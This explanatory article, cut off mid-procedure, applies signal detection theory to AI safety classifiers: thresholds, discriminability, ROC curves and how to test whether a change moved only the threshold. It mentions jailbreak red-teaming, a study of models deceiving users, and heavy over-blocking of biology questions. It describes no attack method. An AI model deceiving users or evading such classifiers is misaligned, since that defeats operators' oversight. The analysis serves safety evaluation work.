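# Whether changing a safety classifier's threshold alters only the balance of false alarms and misses

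## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for content the operator does not want to serve, such as help with a biological weapon. It typically gives each item a numerical score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be unsafe. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every item whose score exceeds it.

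Such a system can flag a safe item, which is a false alarm, or let an unsafe one through, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, and raising it does the reverse. People who work with classifiers often say that moving the threshold does not affect how well the classifier tells safe items from unsafe ones. This idea comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty that took its modern form in statistics and the psychology of perception in the early 1950s. The idea holds under certain conditions, and engineers now also apply it to controls that are not thresholds on a score.

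### A classifier at work

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its language models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. Depending on the subject, the system then either blocks the request or uses fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model.

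Users of those models do not see a score, but developers who use OpenAI's free moderation service do. The worked example in *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the service, is a frame from a war film. On a scale from 0 to 1, the service scores the frame 0.86 for violence and flags it in that category. It scores the frame 0.38 for graphic violence and does not flag it in that category. Because the service returns the scores along with the flags, developers can disregard the flags and apply their own thresholds. At a threshold of 0.3, the same frame would also count as graphic violence, although its score would be unchanged.

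To judge a threshold, an operator needs requests already known to be safe or unsafe. Suppose the operator tests 25 of each and gets the counts below. The counts come from a face-memory test that Wixted (2026) uses as an introductory example in *Signal Detection Theory*.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 21 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 25 |
| Safe requests | 4 (false alarms) | 21 (correct rejections) | 25 |

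The hit rate is the share of unsafe requests that the classifier flags, here 21 out of 25, or 84%. The miss rate is the remaining 16%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe requests that it flags, 4 out of 25, which is also 16%. The hit and false-alarm rates contain everything in the table except the number of requests, and together they are the threshold's operating point. A different threshold would usually have a different operating point.

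These rates are easy to get wrong, and the errors can be large. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-similarity guardrails for AI agents, reconstructed 21 classifiers whose public code had estimated the rates at a given threshold by interpolation instead of counting. For one very simple classifier, the reported false-alarm rate was 50%, but counting the flagged items gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

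Operators of deployed systems often set the false-alarm rate first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots. In a trial, their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. This is not strictly a false-alarm rate, because it is a share of all traffic rather than of safe traffic, but when nearly all traffic is harmless the false-alarm rate can hardly be higher. The flag rate doesn't measure misses, so to look for those the researchers had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to break through the defences.

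### Signal detection theory

Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* begins with someone on a foggy street who wonders whether a person is walking towards them. Footsteps, a smell of perfume and a faint outline combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies between occasions, even when the facts are the same. It tends to be higher when somebody is there, but a quiet approach can produce less evidence than an empty street with an odd echo.

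Signal detection theory models a safety classifier's scores as two overlapping distributions, one for safe items and one for unsafe items, whose scores are generally higher. The share of the unsafe distribution above the threshold is the hit rate, and the share of the safe distribution above it is the false-alarm rate. Discriminability is how well the two distributions are separated. In the theory, the threshold and discriminability can change independently.

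In the standard version both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Two rates are then enough to recover both quantities:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first quantity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. The second, the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A negative c means the classifier flags more readily.

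For the table above, d' = 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2, and c = −½ × (0.99 − 0.99) = 0. The means of the two distributions are therefore about two standard deviations apart, and the threshold is halfway between them.

Wixted compares this with a second case, which has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. Since z(98%) is about 2 and z(50%) is 0, d' is again about 2, even though the second case looks much worse because half of the safe items now set off the alarm. Meanwhile, c has dropped to about −1, so on these assumptions the two cases differ only in where the threshold is set.

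Plain accuracy hides this. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the first case is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. If nine items in ten are unsafe, the first still scores 84% but the second rises to 93%, so the second now ranks higher although neither classifier has changed. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that grades damaged buildings from images, warns that on a benchmark with many dangerous buildings, a model can appear to have learned something when it has only become more likely to call any building dangerous.

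The formulas assume equally wide bell curves, and they fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is a small correction. Wixted, for example, would treat 25 hits out of 25 as 24.5. Operators of safety classifiers aim for false-alarm rates close to zero, so when they test on few safe items, the correction can largely determine the estimate.

The theory can also be used to decide where to put the line. According to Landy, the best position depends on how common each state of the world is and how harmful each error is. In his example of airport baggage screening, bombs are very rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before stopping a suitcase, but missing one is disastrous, which is a reason to stop suitcases on weak evidence. If one item in a thousand is unsafe and a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the two considerations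 cancel out and the line belongs at the midpoint. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Fable 5, a model it considers capable of giving real help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and accepted many false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

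#### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives the classifier an operating point, which consists of a false-alarm rate and a hit rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points for all thresholds, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, to the upper right corner, where it is so low that the classifier flags everything. A classifier that guesses at random stays on the diagonal between these corners. The curve of a useful classifier bows towards the upper left corner, where a classifier would catch every unsafe item and flag no safe one.

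The curve for a d' of 2 passes through both of Wixted's cases and through a stricter setting, with c at +1, where the false-alarm rate is only about 2% but the hit rate has fallen to 50%. In Landy's summary, discriminability determines which curve performance lies on, and bias determines the operating point on that curve.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number that does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A d' of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92. Unlike d', the AUC does not assume that the scores follow bell curves. It depends only on how the scores rank the items, so the miscounted false-alarm rates in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* did not affect it.

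OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports quality as the area under a precision-recall curve, such as 0.875 for violence. These figures are not comparable with the area under a ROC curve (AUC), because precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, changes with the mix of safe and unsafe items in the test.

The word "sensitivity" has two meanings. In medicine it means the hit rate, the share of sick patients whom a test detects. In psychology it usually means d', as it does in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act. Between Wixted's two cases, sensitivity in the medical sense rises from 84% to 98%, while d' stays the same. A doctor who says that a lower threshold makes a test more sensitive and a psychologist who denies it can therefore both be right. Calling d' "discriminability" avoids the confusion.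 The definition of c also varies. Landy measures it from the centre of the no-signal distribution, so his c for the table above would be about 1, not 0.

### Three controls that go by one name

The claim that changing a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other means that the operating point moves along the same ROC curve rather than to a different one. Whether this is true may depend on what the operator changes, and in work on AI safety "threshold" can mean at least three different things.

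One kind of threshold is the cut-off on a recorded score, as in the war-film example. An operator can move it as often as they like without changing the scores. As long as the scores stay the same, it follows from arithmetic that moving the cut-off changes only the balance of false alarms and misses. But OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that policies which rely on the scores may need recalibration. After an upgrade, the same threshold of 0.8 applies to a different set of scores.

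A chatbot's readiness to refuse differs from a classifier's threshold because the chatbot normally produces no score, only an answer or a refusal. Operators can make it more cautious through the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the conversation starts. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested instructions including "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default". Such an instruction may reduce how much suspicion the model needs to refuse, as a lower threshold would, but it is also new text for the model to process and may change how the model reads the request. Gupta and Tanwisuth count the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm, then calculate discriminability (d') and the criterion (c) from the two rates. They point out that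 a higher refusal rate on unsafe requests is ambiguous by itself, since a model may have become better at recognising danger or simply quicker to refuse everything. Because c is calculated from the model's responses and nobody can set it directly, it takes an experiment to find out whether an instruction changed only c.

The remaining control is the reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning a classifier does before its verdict. Some classifiers are language models that write out an analysis before they decide, and an operator can limit the length of that analysis or have the model produce several verdicts and combine them. In theories of decisions that unfold over time, the corresponding quantity is the stopping boundary, the amount of accumulated evidence at which the decision ends. It is easy to confuse with a threshold. *FearCaut-Qwen*, for example, introduces signal detection theory with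 an observer who gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, which describes a stopping boundary. In the standard theory, the observer compares a single number with a threshold. The theory does not include how long the observer looked, although a longer look could well improve the number.

The classifier in the table misses 16% of unsafe requests and flags 16% of safe ones. If the control only trades one error for the other, the operator can cut misses to about 2% by accepting false alarms on half of all safe requests, but can reduce both errors together only by building a better classifier. If the control also changes discriminability, tuning can lower or raise both error rates. Raising d' from 2 to 3 with c still at 0 would bring both down to about 7%. Lowering d' to 1 would push both up to about 31%, but an operator who watched only the refusal rate on a test with equal numbers of safe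 and unsafe requests would see no change, because half of the requests would still be refused.

Anthropic's August 2026 revision of the Fable 5 safeguards shows that it can be hard to tell from outside whether a classifier has improved or only its threshold has moved. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Its diagram of the update shows a boundary moving past a band of harmless requests, much as a threshold would. But Anthropic had also rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new data, and it says the new version better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones (those that could serve research or a weapon). A higher threshold on the old scores could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, but with more misses. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use content, but it gave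 no miss rate for either version, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination.

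## Why moving the threshold on a fixed score only trades one error for the other

Suppose an operator runs a classifier once over a fixed set of requests, stores the scores and compares two thresholds. Every request that scores above the higher threshold also scores above the lower one, so lowering the threshold removes no flags. It only adds flags to requests whose scores lie between the two. Each new flag adds a false alarm if the request is safe and removes a miss if it is unsafe, so lowering the threshold can never reduce false alarms or add misses. Raising it reverses these changes, so it can never add false alarms or reduce misses.

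The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions. It also holds within any part of the test set, such as the requests in one language, but it requires the scores and the requests to stay the same. An engineer can check a real system by comparing the lists of requests flagged before and after the change. In a live service, the requests may change because users react to the new setting.

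Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors, but it can sometimes reduce one without increasing the other. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* points out that error rates on a finite test set change in steps. With 1,500 safe items, the smallest possible step in the false-alarm rate is a fifteenth of a percentage point. At a threshold of 0.5, one classifier in that study caught all 1,495 unsafe items and wrongly flagged 29 of the 1,500 safe ones. Lowering its threshold could only have added false alarms. Raising it to the score of the lowest-scoring unsafe item might have removed some of the 29 false alarms without missing any unsafe items, at least on that test.

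*AERIC* (2026) reports both error rates in a small threshold sweep for the AERIC monitor, which computes a risk score from a language model's internal activations while the model writes an answer. On answers by the model Qwen3-8B, a threshold of 2.39 triggered the monitor on 4.8% of safe answers and, within the first 16 tokens (word fragments), on 76.6% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.39 raised these rates to 10.0% and 89.8%. With a second model, Gemma-4-E4B, a similar change raised the rate on safe answers from 4.8% to 9.5% and the rate on harmful ones from 68.0% to 78.9%. The developers chose the threshold with the highest hit rate among those that triggered on at most 10% of safe answers. Because both rates can only rise as the threshold falls, this amounts to choosing the lowest threshold within that limit.

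The ROC curve and the area under it (AUC) cover all thresholds, so choosing one changes neither. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of models that look for hazards on building sites, therefore counts an intervention as a genuine improvement only if the new operating point lies above the curve traced by moving the threshold on the original scores.

Rescaling the scores does not alter the curve either, as long as it preserves their order. If every score is doubled, a threshold of 6 flags the same requests that a threshold of 3 did before. Landy makes this point for shifting and stretching the scale, but it applies to any order-preserving transformation, including the usual conversion of log-odds into probabilities. A threshold's value therefore has no meaning apart from the scores. Rounding can alter the curve because it can create ties. Tasawong, Ngui and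 colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, note that ready-made services often return only a category such as low, medium or high, or a small whole number. Their customers then have very few thresholds to choose from.

### Precision, accuracy and F1

Many common measures of quality depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe requests follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Discriminability (d') is then 2 at every threshold. A service with this classifier receives a million requests, 1,000 of them unsafe. The table gives the results at three thresholds, including precision (the share of flagged requests that are unsafe) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate).

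| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Safe requests flagged | Unsafe requests flagged | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84% | about 158,500 | 841 | 0.5% | 84.1% | 0.01 |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% | about 9,900 | 371 | 3.6% | 98.9% | 0.07 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% | about 1,000 | 138 | 12% | 99.8% | 0.13 |

The classifier's scores are the same in every row, but precision rises more than twentyfold between the first row and the last, and accuracy and F1 rise as well. A reader who saw only those columns could conclude that the classifier had improved, even though the number of unsafe requests that get through grows from 159 to 862. Accuracy is especially uninformative when unsafe requests are rare, since a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time.

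On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, the same increase in the threshold makes the classifier look worse. F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.54 and then to 0.24, and accuracy falls from 84% to 57%. The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the share of requests that are unsafe. It is about 0.8 on the balanced test and about 3.1 in the service's traffic. An operator who deployed the threshold that maximizes F1 on the balanced test would flag about a fifth of safe requests.

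Comparisons across policies have a related problem. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that scores each item's risk from 0 to 100. A platform can flag items scoring at least 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. They also tested existing classifiers under the three policies, tuning the threshold separately for each policy where possible. Qwen3Guard's F1 on user prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

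The policies also differ in what they count as unsafe, so that drop is not purely an effect of the threshold. Half of the test items are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. Having fewer unsafe items lowers F1 even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% under both policies, F1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.73. This may explain part of Qwen3Guard's drop.

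A low false-alarm rate is also weak evidence of quality by itself. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that dedicated safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. A good classifier with a high threshold could produce such figures, and so could a poor one. *Safety-Flag* links the misses to kinds of content that the classifiers' documentation doesn't cover.

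Some studies report only the share of items above a threshold. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models in 1,052 scenarios for risky behaviour, such as deceiving users. Another language model graded the behaviour against a checklist for each scenario. A scenario counted as risky if the weighted share of checklist items that applied exceeded 0.3. By that standard, glm-5 behaved riskily in 14.5% of scenarios. The figure would have been 48.2% at a threshold of 0.1 and 2.9% at 0.5.

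The ranking of the models changes only slightly with the threshold. The text describes Qwen3-235B as the riskiest model at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, yet the figures it gives for glm-4.7 are higher at both ends of that range. Nobody independently labelled the scenarios as risky or not, so we can't tell from the sweep how many flags were false alarms.

### When d' changes but the scores do not

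Unlike precision and F1, d' is supposed to stay the same when only the threshold moves. It does if the scores of safe and unsafe items follow bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, d' changes with the threshold.

Suppose the unsafe scores in the example keep their mean of 2 but now have a standard deviation of 2. At a threshold of 1, the false-alarm rate is 15.9% and the hit rate is 69%, which gives a d' of 1.5. At a threshold of 2.33, the rates are 1% and 43%, and d' is about 2.16. An analyst who had only the two pairs of rates would report that discriminability had risen by more than 40%, although both pairs come from the same scores.

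The error arises because d' adds two distances measured in different units. Raising the threshold by one point moves it by a full standard deviation of the safe scores but only half a standard deviation of the unsafe ones. Landy describes a case where the signal distribution is three times as wide as the no-signal distribution. Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) turns the ROC curve into a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation without a signal divided by the standard deviation with one. The slope is one third in Landy's case and 1 when the widths are equal.

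This slope, usually called s, leads to a measure that does stay constant. For a safety classifier, s is the standard deviation of the safe scores divided by that of the unsafe scores. Along the line, z(hit rate) changes by s whenever z(false-alarm rate) changes by 1, so z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate) is the same at every threshold. A scaling factor turns this into d_a:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

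In the example, s is 0.5 and the scaling factor is about 1.26. The bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 at a threshold of 1 and −0.165 + 1.165 at a threshold of 2.33. Both sums equal 1, so d_a is about 1.26 at both thresholds. d_a is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, and it equals d' when the standard deviations are the same.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a different version of the formula. It defines s in the same way but has s × z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) in the bracket. With the numbers above, that version gives 1.58 at the first threshold and 2.84 at the second, but d_a should stay the same when only the threshold moves. The version would be correct if s were the inverse ratio.

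The mistake in the printed formula may also have affected Cacioli's calculations. For bell-shaped scores, d_a and the AUC determine each other. The AUC of 0.773 that he reports for one model corresponds to a d_a of about 1.06, but he reports 1.39. The discrepancy could also come from scores that are not bell-shaped, which he acknowledges is possible for some of his models. His AUC figures do not rely on the formula.

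Cacioli's study also suggests that unequal widths are common in language models. He asked three models factual questions and scored each answer by the average log-probability the model assigned to it. Scores for correct answers varied more than scores for wrong ones, and the slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling setting. These scores are for factual answers, so they don't show how wide a safety classifier's distributions are.

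The AERIC sweep shows that d' can also change with the threshold for a safety monitor. The published rates give a d' for Qwen3-8B that rises from about 2.39 to 2.55 when the threshold falls, while Gemma's stays at about 2.1. The monitor and its scores were the same at both thresholds, so the rise cannot be an improvement in discriminability.

A single operating point is not enough to determine whether the widths are equal, because it gives two numbers and the unequal-width model has three unknowns. An operator who has the scores can avoid the problem by calculating the AUC, which is 0.81 in the example with unequal widths.

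Unequal widths also mean that a single threshold is not the best possible rule, because the two bell curves then cross twice, as Landy notes. In the example they cross at about −2.57 and 1.24. If safe and unsafe items are equally common, an item scoring below −2.57 or above 1.24 is more likely to be unsafe than safe, so the ideal rule would flag both ranges. Few operators would flag very low scores, and in the example doing so would catch only about 1% more of the unsafe items.

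### Choosing a threshold from costs

If moving the threshold only exchanges errors, the operator has to decide how many false alarms it is worth accepting to prevent a miss. Signal detection theory turns this decision into a rule. Written in terms of costs, with no cost for correct decisions, Landy's version is to flag an item with score x when

p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe) ≥ (share of safe items / share of unsafe items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

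The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how often unsafe items receive that score divided by how often safe items do. The right side is higher when unsafe items are rarer and lower when a miss is more harmful, as in the baggage-screening example.

The likelihood ratio at the threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve there. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the hit rate in proportion to the height of the unsafe distribution at that point, and the false-alarm rate in proportion to the height of the safe one. The slope is therefore the fall in the miss rate divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate. In the example with equal widths, it is 65 at a threshold of 3.09, 14 at 2.33 and 1 at 1, so the same small increase in the false-alarm rate reduces the miss rate by far less as the threshold falls.

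For the service with a million requests, lowering the threshold from 3.09 to 2.33 adds about 38 false alarms for each additional unsafe request caught. Lowering it from 2.33 to 1 adds about 316 for each, and lowering it from 1 to 0 adds about 2,500. An operator who finds the first ratio acceptable may therefore find the next one too high.

With these distributions and one unsafe request in a thousand, the rule gives the following thresholds:

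| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84% |
| 10,000 | −0.15 | 56% | 98% |

Giving a miss ten times more weight lowers the best threshold by about 1.15, whatever the starting weight. A tenfold increase in the share of unsafe requests has nearly the same effect, because Landy's formula for the best threshold adds the logarithms of two ratios, the weight of a miss to that of a false alarm and the number of unsafe requests to safe ones.

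The calculation also works in reverse, so a limit on false alarms implies how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In this example, an operator who limits false alarms to 0.1% acts as if a miss were only about 15 times as bad. At a limit of 1%, the ratio is about 70. Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance lets the operator skip estimating this ratio, but the choice still implies one, and the operator may not agree with it once it is written down. The ratio depends on the score distributions, so it can't be inferred from the false-alarm rate alone.

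Researchers also choose thresholds without specifying how bad each kind of error is. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which examines classifiers that guard language models, reports two thresholds for each classifier. One maximizes the Youden index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This puts the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, regardless of how rare unsafe requests are. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, that threshold is the right choice only if a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

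The other is a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score among items known to be harmful. It misses none of the known examples, but it depends on a single item and can only fall as the operator collects more examples. In the example with equal widths, ten known unsafe requests would typically put it near 0.5, where it flags about a third of safe requests. With a hundred, it would be near −0.5 and flag about 70%. Unsafe requests the operator has not seen could still score lower.

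People seem to find it hard to follow the cost rule by intuition. Landy reports that when experimenters change the payoffs or the frequency of signals, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

### One threshold for different topics and groups

The subset property holds within each topic and each group of users, so lowering the global threshold cannot reduce false alarms for any of them. But some topics and groups can have many more false alarms than others for each miss avoided.

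One reason is that unsafe requests are more common in some topics than in others. Suppose one request in a hundred is unsafe in one topic and one in ten thousand in another, and scores in both are distributed as in the equal-width example. A threshold of 2.33 gives both topics the same hit and false-alarm rates, but about one flag in four is correct in the first topic and only about one in 270 in the second. Under the cost rule, the second topic would have a higher threshold unless misses there were much more harmful.

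Scores can also differ between groups. If one group's safe requests score half a point higher than everyone else's, their false-alarm rate is 31% instead of 16% at a threshold of 1, and 0.5% instead of 0.1% at a threshold of 3.09. Raising the threshold reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to less than half a percentage point, but the group's rate goes from about twice the others' to nearly five times. Whether the higher threshold is fairer depends on whether one compares the difference between the rates or their ratio.

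*How AI Fails* (2025) found such a difference in a model that scores online posts for toxicity. Harmless posts in African American English tended to receive higher scores than those in Standard American English, and their false-alarm rate was higher at every threshold tested. A single threshold for both dialects can remove a gap of this kind only by flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing.

Measured gaps between groups can also come from the test items. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a study of language models as hate-speech classifiers, the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On sentences that were identical except for the group's name, GLM's excess false-alarm rate for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved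 slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the test included such items only for some groups. Differences in misses mostly persisted on the matched sentences.

How evenly a classifier appears to treat groups can depend on whether false alarms or misses are measured. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) reported that Llama Guard 3's disparity between demographic groups was 0.51 for miss rates but only 0.05 for false-alarm rates. A classifier that seldom flags anything can easily produce this pattern, because its false-alarm rate is close to zero for every group, so the groups' rates cannot differ much.

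Setting a different threshold for each group helps if a group's scores are shifted but still distinguish safe from unsafe items. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports this for languages with little training data. The researchers extracted a harmfulness score from the internal activations of language models and found that thresholds chosen on widely used languages could fit these languages badly. Choosing a new threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved F1.

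A new threshold can't help if the scores separate safe items from harmful ones less well. Tasawong and colleagues had the same 600 pairs of prompts and responses translated from English into seven Southeast Asian languages, so the mix of safe and harmful items stayed the same. For prompts, the average area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, fell by 5.7 points on a scale of 100. For the classifier LlamaGuard-4 12B, it fell from 92.6 to 84.6.

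Giving each language its own threshold does more than move along the overall ROC curve. It is equivalent to adding a correction to the scores of some languages and then applying one threshold to all of them, which changes how requests from different languages rank against each other. Suppose half of the requests are in a language whose scores all run one point too low, and d' is 2 within each language. The AUC for all requests together is then about 0.90. Correcting the shift raises it to 0.92, the value within each language, so the operator can reduce both kinds of error at once.

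## How to test whether a change moved only the threshold

The proof that moving a threshold only trades one error for the other depends on the scores staying fixed, so it doesn't cover a rewritten instruction or a larger reasoning budget. Those changes have to be tested by experiment. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the 1960s to test for what they call selective influence, which means that a manipulation changes one component of a decision and no other.

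### Selective influence in psychology

Saul Sternberg introduced the additive-factors method in 1969 to study stages of thought that nobody can observe separately. Suppose a person has to recognise a digit and then choose a response, and the total time is the sum of the two stages. If blurring the digit slows only recognition, by an average of 40 milliseconds, and making the choice harder slows only the second stage, by an average of 60, the two changes together should add 100 milliseconds. A delay of 130 would mean that the stages don't simply follow one another, or that one of the changes affects both. According to *Noncontextuality with Marginal Selectivity in Reconstructing Mental Architectures* (2015), Sternberg recognised that nobody can test a hypothesis about the stages without assuming that some factors influence them selectively.

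James Townsend extended the idea in 1984 to processes that need not run in sequence. He also proposed a definition of selective influence for components that vary together, but *Selectivity in Probabilistic Causality* (2011) calls it inadequate and adopts one that Ehtibar Dzhafarov published in 2003. *Testing Selective Influence Directly Using Trackball Movement Tasks* (Zhang, Yang and Kujala, 2018) gives a version of Dzhafarov's definition, in which two factors selectively influence two outcomes if each outcome is a function of its own factor and a random source that neither factor affects. The outcomes can share this source, so they may be correlated.

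A simpler check is whether each outcome's distribution stays the same when only the other outcome's factor changes. Passing this check is necessary for selective influence but not sufficient. Suppose each factor has two settings, and each outcome is "yes" half the time at every combination of settings. The outcomes always agree in three of the four combinations and always disagree in the fourth. Both outcomes pass the check, but selective influence fails. Its definition requires the random source to fix what each outcome would be at both settings of its factor, so agreement in three combinations would force agreement in the fourth. *Quantum Entanglement and the Issue of Selective Influences in Psychology* (2012) notes that physicists face a similar problem when they ask whether correlations between entangled particles have a classical explanation.

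An incomplete check can lead to wrong conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had volunteers match a dot or a shape on a screen by adjusting two of its properties with a trackball. The task required both adjustments, but the customary check of response times, used alone, could suggest that people had stopped after one.

### Crossing two factors

The ideal experiment for separating the criterion from discriminability combines every level of a factor meant to change only the criterion with every level of a factor meant to change only discriminability. Cacioli describes experiments on human perception in which payoffs change the criterion and degraded stimuli lower discriminability. For a safety classifier, the factors could be the threshold and how well the unsafe requests are disguised. The table shows the results to expect if moving the threshold leaves the scores unchanged. It assumes that the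 scores for each type of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the means are 0 for safe requests, 2 for openly unsafe ones and 1 for disguised ones.

| Unsafe requests | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 15.9% | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| Open | 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Disguised | 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disguised | 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 1 | 1.5 |

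Discriminability (d') depends only on the disguise. Raising the threshold increases the criterion (c) by 1 for both kinds of request, as it should. But at the same threshold, c is half a point higher for disguised requests, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two means and the disguise moves that midpoint. On Landy's definition, which measures c from the centre of the safe distribution, the disguise has no effect on c. A researcher therefore has to choose a definition of c before deciding what would count as a failure.

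Crossing the factors also reveals effects that a single set of requests would hide. For example, an instruction that helped a model detect harm in disguised requests would raise d' for those requests and leave it unchanged for open ones.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the criterion half of this design on language models. He asked six models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. He told them in some prompts that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in others that 80% did. Stating the higher share should make a model more likely to answer "AI" without helping it tell the texts apart.

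The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. On average, d' changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction. The 95% interval for that change excluded zero in 28 comparisons, compared with about four expected by chance. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d' moved reliably in three.

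Laubrock concludes that the stated share acted mainly on the criterion. That is a reasonable reading, but the accompanying change of 0.14 in d' is not negligible. It is about two fifths of the average drop he attributes to assistant training, so he compares models only on identical prompts.

When more than two components could have changed, researchers can also fit competing models and see which predicts new data best. *Efficient Selection Between Hierarchical Cognitive Models* (Dao, Gunawan and colleagues, 2021) compares 256 models this way to study what changes when people trade accuracy for speed.

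### A procedure for a safety classifier

An engineer can learn a good deal from comparing two settings of a safety classifier, even without a second factor. The first step is to run both settings on the same set of test requests, with the same labels. If the classifier checks a model's answers, the engineer should also store those answers and reuse them, because any difference between the runs could otherwise come from new answers.

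The next step is to run the classifier twice at the same setting. Classifiers that write out an analysis may reach a different verdict each time, and even recorded probabilities can vary. When Laubrock ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, the scores for individual texts differed by up to 0.10 in log-odds. Even this small difference can change the verdict on a request very close to the threshold.

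#### Counting reversals

The engineer can then compare the two settings' verdicts on each request. The "permissive" setting is the one that flags fewer requests overall, and the "cautious" setting is the one that flags more. A reversal is a request that the permissive setting flags but the cautious one lets through. If the scores stay fixed, changing the threshold produces no reversals, because lowering it can only add flags.

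Suppose the engineer tests 100 unsafe and 100 safe requests and gets these counts:

| | Flagged by both | Only by permissive | Only by cautious | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 58 | 12 | 22 | 8 |
| Safe | 1 | 4 | 9 | 86 |

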